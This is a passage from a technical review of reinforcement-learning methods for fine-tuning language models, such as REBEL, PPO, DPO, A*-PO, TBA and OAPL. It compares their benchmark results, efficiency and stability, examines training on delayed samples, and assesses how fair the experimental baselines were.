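At 6.9 billion parameters, REBEL scored 78.1%, RLOO with four responses per prompt scored 77.9%, and PPO scored 77.6%. Gao and colleagues took the PPO score from *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) rather than running PPO at this size, and took the RLOO score from another paper. REBEL's standard deviation was 1.7 points, so the three methods are indistinguishable.

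REBEL's higher win rate does not mean that it optimised the objective better. Gao and colleagues penalised both methods for moving away from the starting model, with a coefficient of 0.05. REBEL subtracts this penalty from the scores, so if each round were solved exactly, it would have the same optimum as PPO even though its reference model changes between rounds. If the reported averages are on the scale used in training, subtracting 0.05 times the KL divergence from the score gives 0.28 for PPO and 0.21 for REBEL at 1.4 billion parameters, and 1.01 and 0.99 at 2.8 billion. REBEL reached a higher score by moving further from the starting model, and the penalty cancelled the gain.

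The judge's preferences also depended on something that neither the score nor the KL divergence measures. PPO and iterative DPO had almost identical scores and divergences at both sizes, but PPO's win rate was more than 4 points higher, a larger gap than REBEL's lead over PPO.

### Fitting the score gap or only its sign

Iterative DPO is the closest control for REBEL's use of score gaps. REBEL beat it by 7.9 points at 1.4 billion parameters and 7.1 at 2.8 billion, more than twice its lead over PPO. This result suggests that the online DPO experiments in the previous section lost some useful information by using the reward model only to rank responses. But β was 1 for REBEL and 0.05 for iterative DPO, so the runs differed in more than the form of the loss.

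In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues sampled five responses from Llama 3 8B Instruct for each of the about 64,000 prompts in UltraFeedback and paired the best with the worst according to a reward model. DPO and the first round of REBEL each made one pass over the same pairs. REBEL then sampled new responses for the whole dataset and repeated the process twice.

AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a language-model judge picks a policy's answers over GPT-4 Turbo's. Its length-controlled version adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers. MT-Bench has 80 questions, and GPT-4 scores the answers out of 10.

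| Policy | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.9% | 22.6% | 22.3% | 8.10 |
| DPO | 44.9% | 41.6% | 34.0% | 8.11 |
| REBEL, round 1 | 48.3% | 41.8% | 34.5% | 8.13 |
| REBEL, round 2 | 50.0% | 48.5% | 30.4% | 8.07 |
| REBEL, round 3 | 49.7% | 48.1% | 30.0% | 8.01 |

After one round, REBEL was clearly ahead of DPO only on the length-controlled measure. Its leads on the other three were tiny.

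The first round was hardly a regression, because Gao and colleagues set β to one millionth. At that value, a score gap of 0.01 gives a target log-ratio of 10,000, which no policy will approach in one pass. The residual therefore stays almost equal to the score gap, and each pair keeps pushing the policy in the same direction with nearly constant strength. In effect, the experiment compared DPO with a policy gradient that weights each pair by its score gap. The learning rate and the single pass over the data determined how far the policy moved.

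More rounds didn't generally help. The second round raised both AlpacaEval figures but lowered Arena-Hard by 4 points, and the third improved none of the scores. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting to the training prompts. Overoptimisation is another possible explanation, because these runs updated the reference model each round and had no penalty for distance from the starting model. β also increased 100-fold after each round, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of rounds.

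### Chat models with learned rewards

To compare REBEL with APA, Gao and colleagues used REBEL to train OpenChat 3.5, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, with the prompts and reward model used to train Starling-LM-7B-alpha. Starling's developers had already trained Starling from OpenChat 3.5 with APA, so Gao and colleagues only had to evaluate it.

| Policy | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | MT-Bench |
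|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 12.2% | 11.7% | 7.69 |
| APA (Starling) | 14.7% | 14.2% | 7.43 |
| REBEL | 17.3% | 12.8% | 8.06 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that REBEL outperformed APA on both benchmarks, but on AlpacaEval it did so only after the length adjustment, and APA had the higher raw win rate. The comparison uses one trained model per method, and the AlpacaEval differences are 1 to 3 points, so the results favor REBEL mildly at best. On six knowledge and reasoning tests, both models scored within about a point of the starting model.

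The gaps were much larger in the GIFT experiments on chat, but the baseline was GRPO, not PPO. Wang trained Qwen2.5 Instruct models with a learned reward model and divided its scores by the square root of response length to counter its bias toward long responses. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, GIFT scored 48.8% and GRPO 35.3% at 7 billion parameters. At 32 billion, they scored 61.4% and 53.1%.

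Response length makes these results hard to interpret. At 7 billion parameters, GIFT's responses were almost twice as long as GRPO's on average (4,291 against 2,203). Its raw win rate was 72.4%, compared with 38.3% for GRPO, so the length adjustment removed more than 20 points. An adjustment that large depends heavily on the statistical model used. With Arena-Hard's own style correction, GIFT scored slightly below GRPO at 7 billion parameters (3.0 against 3.2) and well above it at 32 billion (15.3 against 7.7). Wang notes that summing the log-ratios over tokens, as GIFT does, implicitly favours longer responses.

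GIFT also scored higher than GRPO on all seven of Wang's other benchmarks at both sizes. The gaps ranged from under 0.1 to over 5 points, and Wang says several are within single-seed noise.

### Mathematics with checkable answers

Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared A\*-PO with PPO, GRPO and REBEL in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*. They trained Qwen2.5 base models on 7,500 competition problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, along with training time and peak memory on four H100 processors. A\*-PO's time includes sampling eight responses per prompt before training.

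| | PPO | GRPO | REBEL | A\*-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B: accuracy | 57.0% | 58.0% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| 1.5B: hours | 10.8 | 15.0 | 10.3 | 6.9 |
| 1.5B: peak memory | 43% | 42% | 63% | 42% |
| 7B: accuracy | 74.4% | 73.2% | 74.6% | 76.2% |
| 7B: hours | 20.5 | 20.2 | 14.7 | 11.0 |
| 7B: peak memory | 93% | 78% | 99% | 77% |

With 500 problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, so the table shows no clear difference in accuracy at either model size. At 7 billion parameters, A\*-PO took a little over half as long as PPO. It also ended closest to the starting model, with a KL divergence of 0.078, compared with 0.133 for PPO and 0.172 for GRPO.

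REBEL's results are useful here because it was a baseline rather than the proposed method. Across three model sizes and four test sets, it beat PPO in 11 of 12 comparisons, usually by 1 to 4 points. These comparisons are not independent, since they come from three pairs of trained models. REBEL also matched or exceeded A\*-PO in 9 of the 12, so A\*-PO's advantage over REBEL is in efficiency, not accuracy.

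Brantley and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with responses of up to 16,384 tokens. Averaged over four mathematics contests, single-answer accuracy was 21.6% for A\*-PO, 21.5% for PPO and 21.0% for GRPO. With 32 attempts per problem, the PPO model solved 55.0% and the A\*-PO model 50.8%, a difference of five problems out of 120.

In these runs, A\*-PO worked more like a policy gradient with a stored baseline than like reward fitting. Its derivation uses one β, but Brantley and colleagues used 0.5 to estimate each prompt's soft value and 0.001 for training. This mismatch is tolerable only because the samples are fresh. Suppose the starting model solves a problem half the time. The soft value at β = 0.5 is 0.72, so a correct answer has a residual of 0.28 and a target log-ratio of 283. With the matching soft value of 0.9993, the target would be 0.69, which corresponds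 to doubling the answer's probability.

Wang also tested GIFT on checkable mathematics, again without comparing it with PPO. With 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models, GIFT learned faster than GRPO on two sets of problems and had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. On one set, the smaller model had higher training accuracy with GRPO than with GIFT, but lower test accuracy. Wang then trained two newer base models, Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters and Qwen3.5 with 35 billion, and tested them on contest problems. GIFT learned faster and did better overall than GRPO, DAPO and GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization), with larger gains on Qwen3.5. These baselines are stronger than GRPO alone, but the tests don't show how GIFT compares with a method that has a value network.

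### Time and memory

REBEL generates two responses per prompt and PPO only one, but PPO trains a value network as well as the policy. Gao and colleagues measured speed and peak memory on the summarisation task with 2.8-billion-parameter models, averaging over 100 batches of 512 prompts. REBEL was faster than PPO and had lower peak memory. Iterative DPO and RLOO with two responses per prompt used about as much time and memory as REBEL but had lower win rates, while RLOO with four responses was slower and used more memory.

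The memory result reversed in the mathematics experiments. REBEL used about 20 percentage points more of the available memory than PPO at 1.5 billion parameters and 6 points more at 7 billion. With responses of up to 16,384 tokens, REBEL ran out of memory. Brantley and colleagues explain that REBEL must process two responses together in each update. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the second response took little extra memory there, but a long one can take more than PPO's value network. Five of the seven A\*-PO researchers had also worked on REBEL, so these measurements don't come from a rival group.

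A\*-PO trains on one response per prompt and has no value network. Brantley and colleagues claim that it cuts peak memory by more than 30%. On the competition problems, it did so only against REBEL at the two smaller model sizes. Compared with PPO, it saved 2% at 1.5 billion parameters and 17% at 7 billion, and compared with GRPO it never saved more than 2%.

GRPO's long training time relative to A\*-PO depends partly on how Brantley and colleagues divided the data into updates. They gave GRPO two responses per prompt and say that it performed twice as many updates as A\*-PO, so other GRPO recipes may compare differently.

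### Sample efficiency

REBEL and PPO each made one pass over the same 117,000 or so prompts, but REBEL generated and scored about 234,000 responses, twice as many as PPO. The comparison is fair by number of prompts and favours REBEL by computing time. Because PPO was not tested with that many responses, REBEL's lead on summaries is not evidence that it learns more from each response.

Gao and colleagues did match the number of reward queries in an experiment on images. They trained a fast image generator derived from Stable Diffusion on 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal. The reward was a network's prediction of how people would rate an image's beauty from 1 to 10. The baseline used PPO's clipped objective but no value network. Over three seeds, REBEL's reward rose faster early in training, and the two methods ended at a similar level. After a search over batch sizes and learning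 rates, REBEL's learning rate was three times the baseline's, and the baseline clipped any probability ratio more than 0.0001 away from 1. REBEL's loss may allow the higher learning rate, but the curves don't show how much of the faster early rise came from the loss and how much from the learning rate.

Zhu and colleagues compared APA, PPO and advantage-weighted regression (AWR) after equal numbers of training steps, and so equal amounts of data. In one experiment, they trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to answer questions from Stack Exchange, with a reward model learned from users' votes. They adjusted the settings so that the three methods ended at a similar KL divergence. APA quickly reached a higher reward than PPO or AWR, and GPT-4 preferred its answers to PPO's. In the other experiment, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, APA had the highest reward at 125 million,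 1 billion and 6 billion parameters, with three seeds at each size. The reward came from the model used in training, so overoptimisation could account for some of the gain in this second experiment.

Zhu and colleagues also found that PPO without its KL penalty could match APA's sample efficiency, but it then moved further from the starting model for the same reward. APA's advantage is therefore that it gains more reward for a given KL divergence, and clipping did not cause PPO's slower learning.

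### Stability

REBEL's results varied about as much across seeds as PPO's, so consistency is not a reason to prefer it. The standard deviation of the win rate on summaries was 1.35 points for REBEL and 1.42 for PPO at 1.4 billion parameters, and 1.32 for REBEL and 1.30 for PPO at 2.8 billion.

The evidence about collapse is better. On the helpfulness and harmlessness data, PPO's reward began to fall after some steps at 125 million and 1 billion parameters, while APA and AWR remained stable. Zhu and colleagues attribute the falls to PPO's KL controller, which adjusts the penalty during training according to how far the policy has moved. They saw fewer problems with PPO on larger models and suggest that smaller batches may be one reason. The result is therefore evidence against that controller on small models, but it doesn't show that PPO with a fixed penalty would collapse on a large one.

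AWR also uses regression, but it was unstable on Stack Exchange at every setting Zhu and colleagues tried. Its loss exploded at β = 0.1, the value they used for APA, so they raised β to 1. They attribute the instability to AWR's target, which changes with the sampling policy every round.

Few of these experiments measure how sensitive the methods are to their settings. Brantley and colleagues report that one pair of β values worked for A\*-PO across all their datasets and model sizes, but all of those tasks used rewards of 0 and 1. Reward models differ in scale, and REBEL's β ranged from 1 on summaries to one millionth on Llama 3. Removing the clip means there are fewer settings to choose, but β must still be chosen to suit the reward model.

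### PPO-OR: repairing the clip

If clipping causes PPO's problems, another remedy is to replace the clip and keep the rest of the algorithm. Rane and colleagues did this in July 2026 with PPO-OR, where OR stands for Output Reset, a technique from training classifiers. For each token, let ρ be the log of its current probability divided by its probability at sampling. If the advantage is positive, the loss is

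max(0, 0.2 − ρ)²

If the advantage is negative, the sign of ρ is reversed. A token with a positive advantage and ρ = 0.05 gets a push of 0.30, twice the remaining distance of 0.15. At ρ = 0.19 the push is 0.02, and beyond 0.2 it is zero. PPO's push stays strong until ρ = 0.18 (for ε = 0.2), where the clip removes it all at once.

PPO-OR regresses a log-ratio on a target, as reward fitting does, but its target is always 0.2 or −0.2, so an advantage of 2 has the same effect as an advantage of 0.01. The loss is also zero when a token's log-ratio overshoots the target, whereas a reward-fitting loss would push the log-ratio back toward it.

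The seed results in the first section were opposite for PPO and GRPO, so the new loss did not consistently improve or stabilize training. The reward model also limits what can be concluded from the scores, because it agreed with people on only 60–61% of its training pairs, where guessing would get 50%.

Rane and colleagues also measured how far each policy had moved from the policy that generated its latest batch. In the PPO runs, with or without the new loss, the average token's log-ratio ended between 0.3 and 0.5 in absolute value, beyond the point where either loss stops moving it further from zero. In the GRPO runs it was mostly between 5 and 13, so a typical token's probability had changed by a factor of at least 148 since sampling. A smooth loss did not consistently reduce this drift.

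With drift this large, the GRPO baseline was not training stably. GRPO's clip doesn't limit the loss when a token with a negative advantage becomes more probable. If the token's probability rises by a factor of 400 and its advantage is −1, it contributes −400 to the objective. This probably explains the peaks in the hundreds that Rane and colleagues saw in individual runs. They trained on one consumer graphics card, with four prompts per batch and two responses per prompt for GRPO. They say that their results do not establish general superiority over PPO or GRPO.

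### Were the PPO baselines poorly tuned?

PPO has many settings, and researchers who propose a replacement have little incentive to tune them thoroughly. The settings used vary considerably between comparisons.

| Comparison | Reward | Baseline settings |
|---|---|---|
| REBEL and PPO, summaries, 1.4B and 2.8B | Learned | Code from a published PPO replication; learning rate and KL penalty shared with REBEL |
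| REBEL and PPO, summaries, 6.9B | Learned | PPO result from the replication paper |
| REBEL and clipped policy gradient, images | Learned | Search over batch size and learning rate |
| APA and PPO | Learned | Defaults of trlX, a public library |
| PPO-OR and PPO | Learned | Shared with PPO-OR, except for the margin and the clip |
| A\*-PO, PPO and GRPO | Checkable | Shared settings; two responses per prompt for GRPO |
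| GIFT and GRPO | Both | Same training protocol and computation per step |

The objection is strongest against the APA experiments. The trlX defaults follow the original PPO paper's suggestions, which predate the use of PPO on language models. When Zhu and colleagues changed one part of this setup, the KL penalty, PPO became as sample-efficient as APA.

The objection that PPO was poorly tuned is weaker against REBEL's summarization results. Gao and colleagues built their PPO runs on code from *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, a project devoted to making PPO work on this task. They also took four passes over each batch with a clip range of 0.2, so the clip could take effect. But REBEL led by about 3 points at the two smaller model sizes, where they ran PPO themselves, and by only 0.5 at 6.9 billion parameters, where they used the N+ project's own PPO result. We would expect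 this pattern if their PPO runs were slightly below their best. It could also have other causes, since the 6.9-billion-parameter runs trained every parameter while the smaller ones trained only low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights.

PPO baselines can vary greatly between papers. On the same summarisation data with Pythia 2.8B, Gao and colleagues' PPO beat offline DPO by 13.7 points, while Ackermann and colleagues' PPO lost to DPO by 17.5. The judges, reward models and training details differed, but this 31-point difference is about ten times REBEL's lead over PPO. Gao and colleagues also cite earlier work in which REINFORCE, the simplest related method, could outperform PPO on language models, but they find that a properly optimised PPO still performs better.

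Poor tuning can't explain all of the evidence. REBEL beat PPO on nearly every mathematics test in a paper about a different method, though with shared settings and overlapping researchers. Some of the savings in computing time also come from not having to train a value network. And if PPO needs a specialist to perform well while REBEL doesn't, that is a practical advantage for REBEL. To show this, researchers would have to give both methods the same number of trial runs and compare the typical result as well as the best, which none of these comparisons did.

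## Experiments with delayed and reused samples

Large training runs usually learn from slightly old samples, because generating and training at the same time is faster than alternating between them. Reward fitting should in theory suit this setup, since the age of a response doesn't change which policy minimises the loss. Some reward-fitting methods have trained well on samples hundreds of updates old, but another became unstable with a delay of only a few updates. Policy gradients can also be made to tolerate delay.

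### Why samples are out of date

Fast generation and fast training need different software. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Asynchronous RLHF* that vLLM, a library built for generation, generated responses from a 7-billion-parameter model 12 times as fast as a popular training library did. Engineers therefore often run the two jobs on separate groups of processors, but if the jobs take turns, one group is always idle.

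Suppose that generating a batch takes 60 seconds and training on it takes 40. If the two steps run in sequence, 100 updates take 10,000 seconds, and the generating processors are idle 40% of the time and the training processors 60%. If they run in parallel, the generator starts a new batch as soon as it finishes the last one, and 100 updates take 6,040 seconds. But the generator starts batch 3 when the policy has been trained only on batch 1. The trainer finishes batch 2 before it starts on batch 3, so by then the policy is one update ahead of the one that generated the responses.

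The delay of a sample is the number of updates between the policy that generated it and the policy that trains on it. On-policy samples have a delay of 0. A system that copies new weights to the generator every 50 updates has delays of up to about 50. With longer delays, the weights are copied less often, which Lambert notes makes it easier to spread training over several data centres.

Methods that compare responses within a group add to the delay. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that GRPO can't train on a group until its slowest response is finished, and the others get older while they wait. Reward-fitting losses that use a group mean have the same problem unless they can fill the group with stored responses. DRO-V gets the prompt's value from a network and A\*-PO gets it from earlier samples, so both can use each response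 as soon as it arrives.

Generation and training can run in parallel without old samples. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a strictly on-policy pipeline that does this. In the example above, if responses finish at a steady pace and the trainer computes each one's gradient on arrival, it can apply the update shortly after the last response finishes. This saves nearly as much time as the delayed version. But the update still has to wait for the longest response, so tolerating delay is most useful when response lengths vary widely.

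### PPO and online DPO as the delay grows

Noukhovitch and colleagues measured the effect of delay on the Reddit summarisation task, using a learned reward model. A larger "gold" reward model replaced human annotators, both for labelling the training comparisons and for evaluating the final summaries. In each round, a 410-million-parameter policy generated N batches of responses and was then updated once on each batch, so the delay ranged from 0 to N − 1 updates. Every run had 256 updates, so with N = 64 the policy generated new responses only four times.

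PPO's win rate was highest at N = 1, about the same at N = 2, and fell roughly with the logarithm of N after that. But at a given distance from the starting model, the win rate was about the same for every N. Delay seems to have slowed PPO's training rather than led it to worse policies, so longer training might have recovered some of the lost win rate.

PPO was the best method on fresh samples, but both PPO and RLOO lost much more performance than online DPO as N grew. At N = 64, only online DPO learned a reasonable amount. Online DPO trains on two responses per prompt, so the researchers also tried plain supervised training on the better of two responses. That method also degraded with delay, and they suggest that contrasting the two responses makes online DPO robust. REBEL and CoPG also contrast two responses, but the experiment did not test any reward-fitting loss.

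Larger policies tolerated delay better. With a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, even the N = 64 run ended close to the best result. A larger reward model did not have this effect.

The researchers then ran generation and training in parallel, with a delay of one update and online DPO as the loss. They trained a chatbot from Llama 3.1 8B with a learned reward model. GPT-4o preferred its answers to human-written ones 57.2% of the time, the same rate as for the sequential run, and the parallel run took 38% less time. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems with checkable answers, the parallel run scored 52.6% in 129 minutes and the sequential run 52.2% in 218 minutes. The paper describes this as 68% faster, which refers to the increase in speed; the parallel run took 41% less time.

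The chatbot comparison better measures how much time running in parallel saves, because both runs generated text with vLLM. In the summary experiments, the sequential runs generated text with the slower training library, so some of the parallel runs' advantage came from faster software.

Noukhovitch and colleagues also reused samples, taking two or three updates on each batch instead of one. At 410 million and 1 billion parameters, this raised the win rate for a given number of generated responses. But the policy also moved further from the starting model to reach a given win rate, which increased the risk of overoptimisation.

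### A replay buffer with the group loss

*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) combined delayed generation with a reward-fitting loss. In its system, TBA, several "searcher" processors continuously generate responses with an old copy of the policy, score them, and add them to a replay buffer. A separate trainer draws groups of 20 responses per prompt from the buffer. Every k updates, the searchers receive new weights and the trainer receives new responses.

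The loss comes from research on GFlowNets, which are models that learn to produce objects with probabilities proportional to a given reward. For each response it is

( log Ẑ(x) + log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β )²

where log Ẑ(x) is the average of r/β − log(π_θ/π_ref) over the group. Multiplying the loss by β² gives (R_i − R̄)², the squared distance of a response's penalised score from the group mean. TBA therefore uses the same group loss as off-policy AGRO.

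The normaliser estimate changes during training. If a group contains one copy of each of the three example responses, with rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1, a uniform reference and β = 0.5, then β log Ẑ starts at the average score, 1.833. It reaches the true soft value, 2.125, only when the policy reaches π\*. At π\*, every response has the same penalised score, so a group can mix responses of different ages without changing the optimum.

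On the summarisation task, which uses a learned reward model, TBA matched PPO. With 410-million-parameter policies, both won 86% of comparisons against human-written summaries according to the gold reward model, while online DPO won 85% and RLOO 82%. All four policies ended at almost the same distance from the starting model. Bartoldson and colleagues took the PPO, online DPO and RLOO results from the *Asynchronous RLHF* experiments.

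TBA's gain was in speed: on four A100 processors, it was about five times as fast as parallel online DPO, or 3.8 times as fast with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Running in parallel can't explain the difference, because both methods did so. TBA's shortest run trained on about 41,000 responses, compared with about 131,000 in Noukhovitch and colleagues' standard run, so much of the time saved came from training on less data.

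Half of the responses in these summarisation runs came from the latest exchange of weights and were at most 19 updates old. The rest could be of any age. When Bartoldson and colleagues cut the recent share from 50% to 40%, the win rate fell from 82% to 67%, while a share of 60% gave 80%. Cutting the recent share also increased selection by score, because the trainer chose the other responses partly for their high scores. The drop may reflect a limit on how much old data the method tolerates, but the added selection could also have contributed.

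On GSM8K, TBA averaged 54.6% over three runs of 82 minutes each. Earlier papers reported 52.6% in 129 minutes for parallel online DPO and 50.3% in 864 minutes for PPO. The 2-point lead over online DPO is about as large as the spread of TBA's runs, which scored 53.9%, 54.1% and 55.8%.

The mathematics results were also more sensitive to delay. TBA worked best when 95% of the samples were recent and the searchers received new weights every two updates, which limited the delay of the recent samples to three updates. With new weights every four updates, which allows a delay of seven, training was unstable until the researchers raised the final β from 0.004 to 0.005. Off-policy reward fitting can therefore be unstable even at short delays, and how much delay it tolerates depends partly on the strength of the penalty.

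Bartoldson and colleagues also tested automated red-teaming, in which one model learns to write prompts that make another produce harmful text. A learned classifier supplies the reward. With Llama models, TBA cut the training time from 37.4 hours to 5.7, but it used eight processors instead of one, so total processor time rose from 37.4 to 45.6 hours. With GPT-2, total processor time fell from 11.9 to 6.8 hours, but the prompts were much less varied.

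In the conference version, Bartoldson and colleagues extended the tests to models as large as Qwen 2.5 7B and added a comparison with Dr. GRPO, a modified form of GRPO. They report that TBA keeps its accuracy as the delay grows and trains at least four times as fast.

### AGRO and Soft Policy Optimization

Tang and colleagues tested AGRO on MATH, a set of competition problems with checkable answers, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. On fresh samples, the full on-policy version raised test accuracy by 7 points, compared with 4 for a policy gradient with a KL penalty. Both figures are averages of two seeds. The larger gain came from an extra gradient term in the on-policy version, so it is not evidence about how AGRO performs on old samples. Without that term, AGRO and the policy gradient performed about the same, as the theory predicts for fresh samples.

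They then replaced about half of each batch with responses from earlier in training. The off-policy version of AGRO learned more slowly than it did on fresh samples, but it gained as much reward for a given KL divergence. There was no significant difference between it and the regularised policy gradient trained on the same mixture. Few other comparisons give a reward-fitting loss and a policy gradient equally old samples.

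The methods differed only when every sample came from the starting model. AGRO then reached a higher peak than the regularised policy gradient, and a policy gradient without a penalty collapsed after repeated passes over the data. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that AGRO can also become unstable when the samples are far enough from the current policy, and suggest that adding importance ratios might help.

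A small β helps explain why replay might make so little difference. With β = 0.001, the value in the main on-policy runs, the penalty changes a residual by 0.1 only when the log-ratio reaches 100. At smaller log-ratios, AGRO's update is almost the same as a policy gradient that subtracts the group's mean score.

Cohen and colleagues compared Soft Policy Optimization with PPO on programming contests, where tests check each program. They report that their method solved more problems within ten attempts, used less memory, and benefited from off-policy data. This supports reusing old programs, but the method also removes PPO's value network, so its advantage over PPO can't be attributed to old data alone.

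### Delays of hundreds of updates

The longest delays come from Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*. Their method, OAPL, uses the old policy that generates the samples as the reference. Call it π_L. For each response the loss is

( r(x,y) − V̂(x) − β log(π_θ(y|x) / π_L(y|x)) )²

where V̂(x) is A\*-PO's estimate of the soft value, computed from a group of π_L's responses. Every L updates, the generator receives the current weights, π_L becomes the current policy, and the trainer discards its stored responses. Unlike TBA, OAPL can't mix responses from different policies in one group, because its soft value is an average over π_L's responses in particular.

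Ritter and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on mathematics problems, using OAPL with L = 50 and, for comparison, GRPO. The GRPO samples were at most one update old, and importance ratios corrected for the difference. Over three runs each, OAPL scored higher on all three sets of contest problems, whether the model had one, five or ten attempts. OAPL also trained more steadily, and remained stable in a run with L = 100.

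GRPO's outputs became much less varied during training, whereas OAPL's did not. Ritter and colleagues attribute the difference to OAPL's penalty for moving away from π_L and to how rarely π_L changes. Their GRPO runs had neither feature, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the squared loss from that of the slow-moving reference. It also doesn't show how GRPO would have performed with a delay of 50. A fairer comparison would use a policy gradient with the same delay and a KL penalty towards the same π_L.

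The programming experiment had a delay of about 400 updates. Ritter and colleagues generated eight programs per problem with a 14-billion-parameter model, discarded the problems it never solved, and trained it on the rest for one pass without generating new programs. They then used the trained model to generate programs for 4,000 of the problems and made four passes over those programs. On 279 test problems, the resulting model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, a public model trained from the same starting point with a modified GRPO.

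OAPL used about 200,000 programs and DeepCoder about 650,000, or about 580,000 if each program from an early stage with a shorter length limit counts as half. OAPL used far fewer programs either way, but Ritter and colleagues picked the best of its last four checkpoints using the same test problems. They also could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score of 60.6% and compared OAPL with the lower score they measured.

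OAPL's experiments depart from its theory because Ritter and colleagues used one β to estimate the soft value and a much smaller one in the loss, as Brantley and colleagues did with A\*-PO. They tried 1 and 5 for the estimate, and 0.01 and 0.001 for the loss. Suppose half of the old policy's answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With a β of 1 for the estimate and 0.01 for the loss, V̂ is 0.62, while the soft value that matches the loss is 0.993. OAPL trains on old samples, so with this error its loss no longer has the exact KL-regularised optimum, and its good results can't be credited to the theorem alone.

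The squared loss can still restrain the policy. A wrong answer in this example has a target log-ratio of −62. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, that is an average change in log-probability of only 0.0062 per token, which training might well reach within 50 updates. If the log-ratio falls below the target, the update pushes the answer's probability back up. A policy gradient without the penalty would keep pushing it down for as long as the answer remained in the data.

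Delays measured in updates are hard to compare across papers because updates differ in size. Common optimisers such as Adam move each parameter by roughly the learning rate per step. TBA's learning rate on GSM8K was ten times OAPL's on mathematics, so seven TBA updates could move the parameters nearly as far as 70 OAPL updates. A better measure would be the KL divergence between the policy that generated a sample and the policy being trained on it.

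### Policy gradients that tolerate delay

PPO's clipping works poorly on delayed samples because it measures change from the policy that generated them. A token's probability ratio can already be past the clipping limit when its batch reaches the trainer, and the token then contributes no gradient, even on the first step.

Asynchronous versions of GRPO avoid this by using two ratios. The first is the token's probability at the start of the current training round divided by its probability at sampling, and it weights the sample. The second is the token's current probability divided by its probability at the start of the round, so it begins at 1, and the clip applies only to this ratio. NVIDIA's documentation, *Train with Async GRPO*, describes an importance-sampling correction as "required for convergence", and its example limits the age of samples to one update.

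Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that at longer delays a few responses with very large weights dominate each update. They track this with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each response. Four responses with equal weights have an effective size of 4. If the weights are 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the effective size is about 1.2, so the batch is hardly more informative than a single response.

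The VCPO method lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and chooses a baseline that minimises the variance of the off-policy gradient. Training was reportedly stable on mathematics and general reasoning with samples 128 updates old. This is the best evidence that long delays don't require a squared loss, since the delay is longer than any in OAPL's mathematics experiments. That delay is still shorter than the 400 updates in OAPL's programming experiment, and lowering the learning rate can slow training.

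Another approach is to limit or remove the importance ratios. Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), which Le Roux and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives good responses a weight of 1 and weights bad responses by their importance ratio, capped at 1. If a bad response is now 100 times less likely under the policy than when it was sampled, its weight is 0.01, so training does much less to lower its probability further. No weight can exceed 1, which keeps the variance down. Ritter and colleagues describe other methods that delete tokens or whole responses with extreme ratios, and object that these discard potentially useful data.

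AsymRE lowers the baseline instead of using ratios. The three-response example shows why this helps when there is no KL penalty. With data frequencies of (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) and the average score as the baseline, the average step raises the logit of response 2 the most, whatever the current policy is. This never stops, so the policy ends up always giving response 2, which is only the second best. If the baseline is 0.1 lower, the policy settles near (0.375, 0.625, 0). It no longer collapses to a single response, but it still prefers the wrong one. TOPR with the average as its baseline would end near (0.47, 0.53, 0).

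Arnal and colleagues prove that this kind of update improves on the sampling policy when the baseline is below that policy's average reward, but they do not prove that it reaches the best policy. They tested AsymRE on bandit problems and on language models solving reasoning tasks. New samples from the improved policy allow further progress, so the delay determines how often the method can correct its bias.

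*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* goes further and argues that the ordinary group-relative policy gradient already has an off-policy justification. When the policy equals the reference, every implied reward is zero, so the gradient of the group loss is

−(β/n) Σ_i (r_i − r̄) ∇log π_θ(y_i|x)

Apart from the constant, this is the usual policy gradient with the group's mean score as its baseline, and the derivation holds for responses from any source. A group-relative step is therefore the first step of reward fitting with the current policy as the reference. The two methods differ only from the second step on, when reward fitting also subtracts the implied rewards.

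This argument makes the division between the two families less sharp. It also suggests that a policy gradient will work with old samples as long as something else limits how far the policy moves, such as a KL penalty, a small learning rate or frequent new data. But as the AsymRE example shows, repeated steps on the same data can still lead to a bad policy even when the first step is in the right direction.

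### From checkable answers to learned rewards

Of the experiments with delayed samples, only Noukhovitch and colleagues' summarization and chatbot experiments and TBA's summarization experiments used rewards learned from preferences. The red-teaming classifier was also a learned reward, but for harmful text. The time saved by running generation and training in parallel depends on the hardware and the lengths of responses, so the mathematics results on this also apply to learning from preferences. The growth in the variance of importance ratios applies too, and mathematics is the harder test of it because long answers make the ratios more extreme than short summaries do.

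When a program checks the answer, every correct response earns the same reward, so it doesn't matter if TOPR or AsymRE favours the correct responses that were common in the old data. But a learned reward scores some acceptable responses higher than others, and in the example above the same bias leaves the second-best response more likely than the best. Success on mathematics is therefore weaker evidence for these methods in RLHF.

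OAPL's moving reference is also safer when answers can be checked. Ritter and colleagues do not penalise leaving the starting model, because they aim to maximise the number of correct answers. With a learned reward model, OAPL would run the same risk of overoptimisation as REBEL. It would need an additional penalty for leaving the starting model, and a test of whether that penalty reduces its tolerance for delay.

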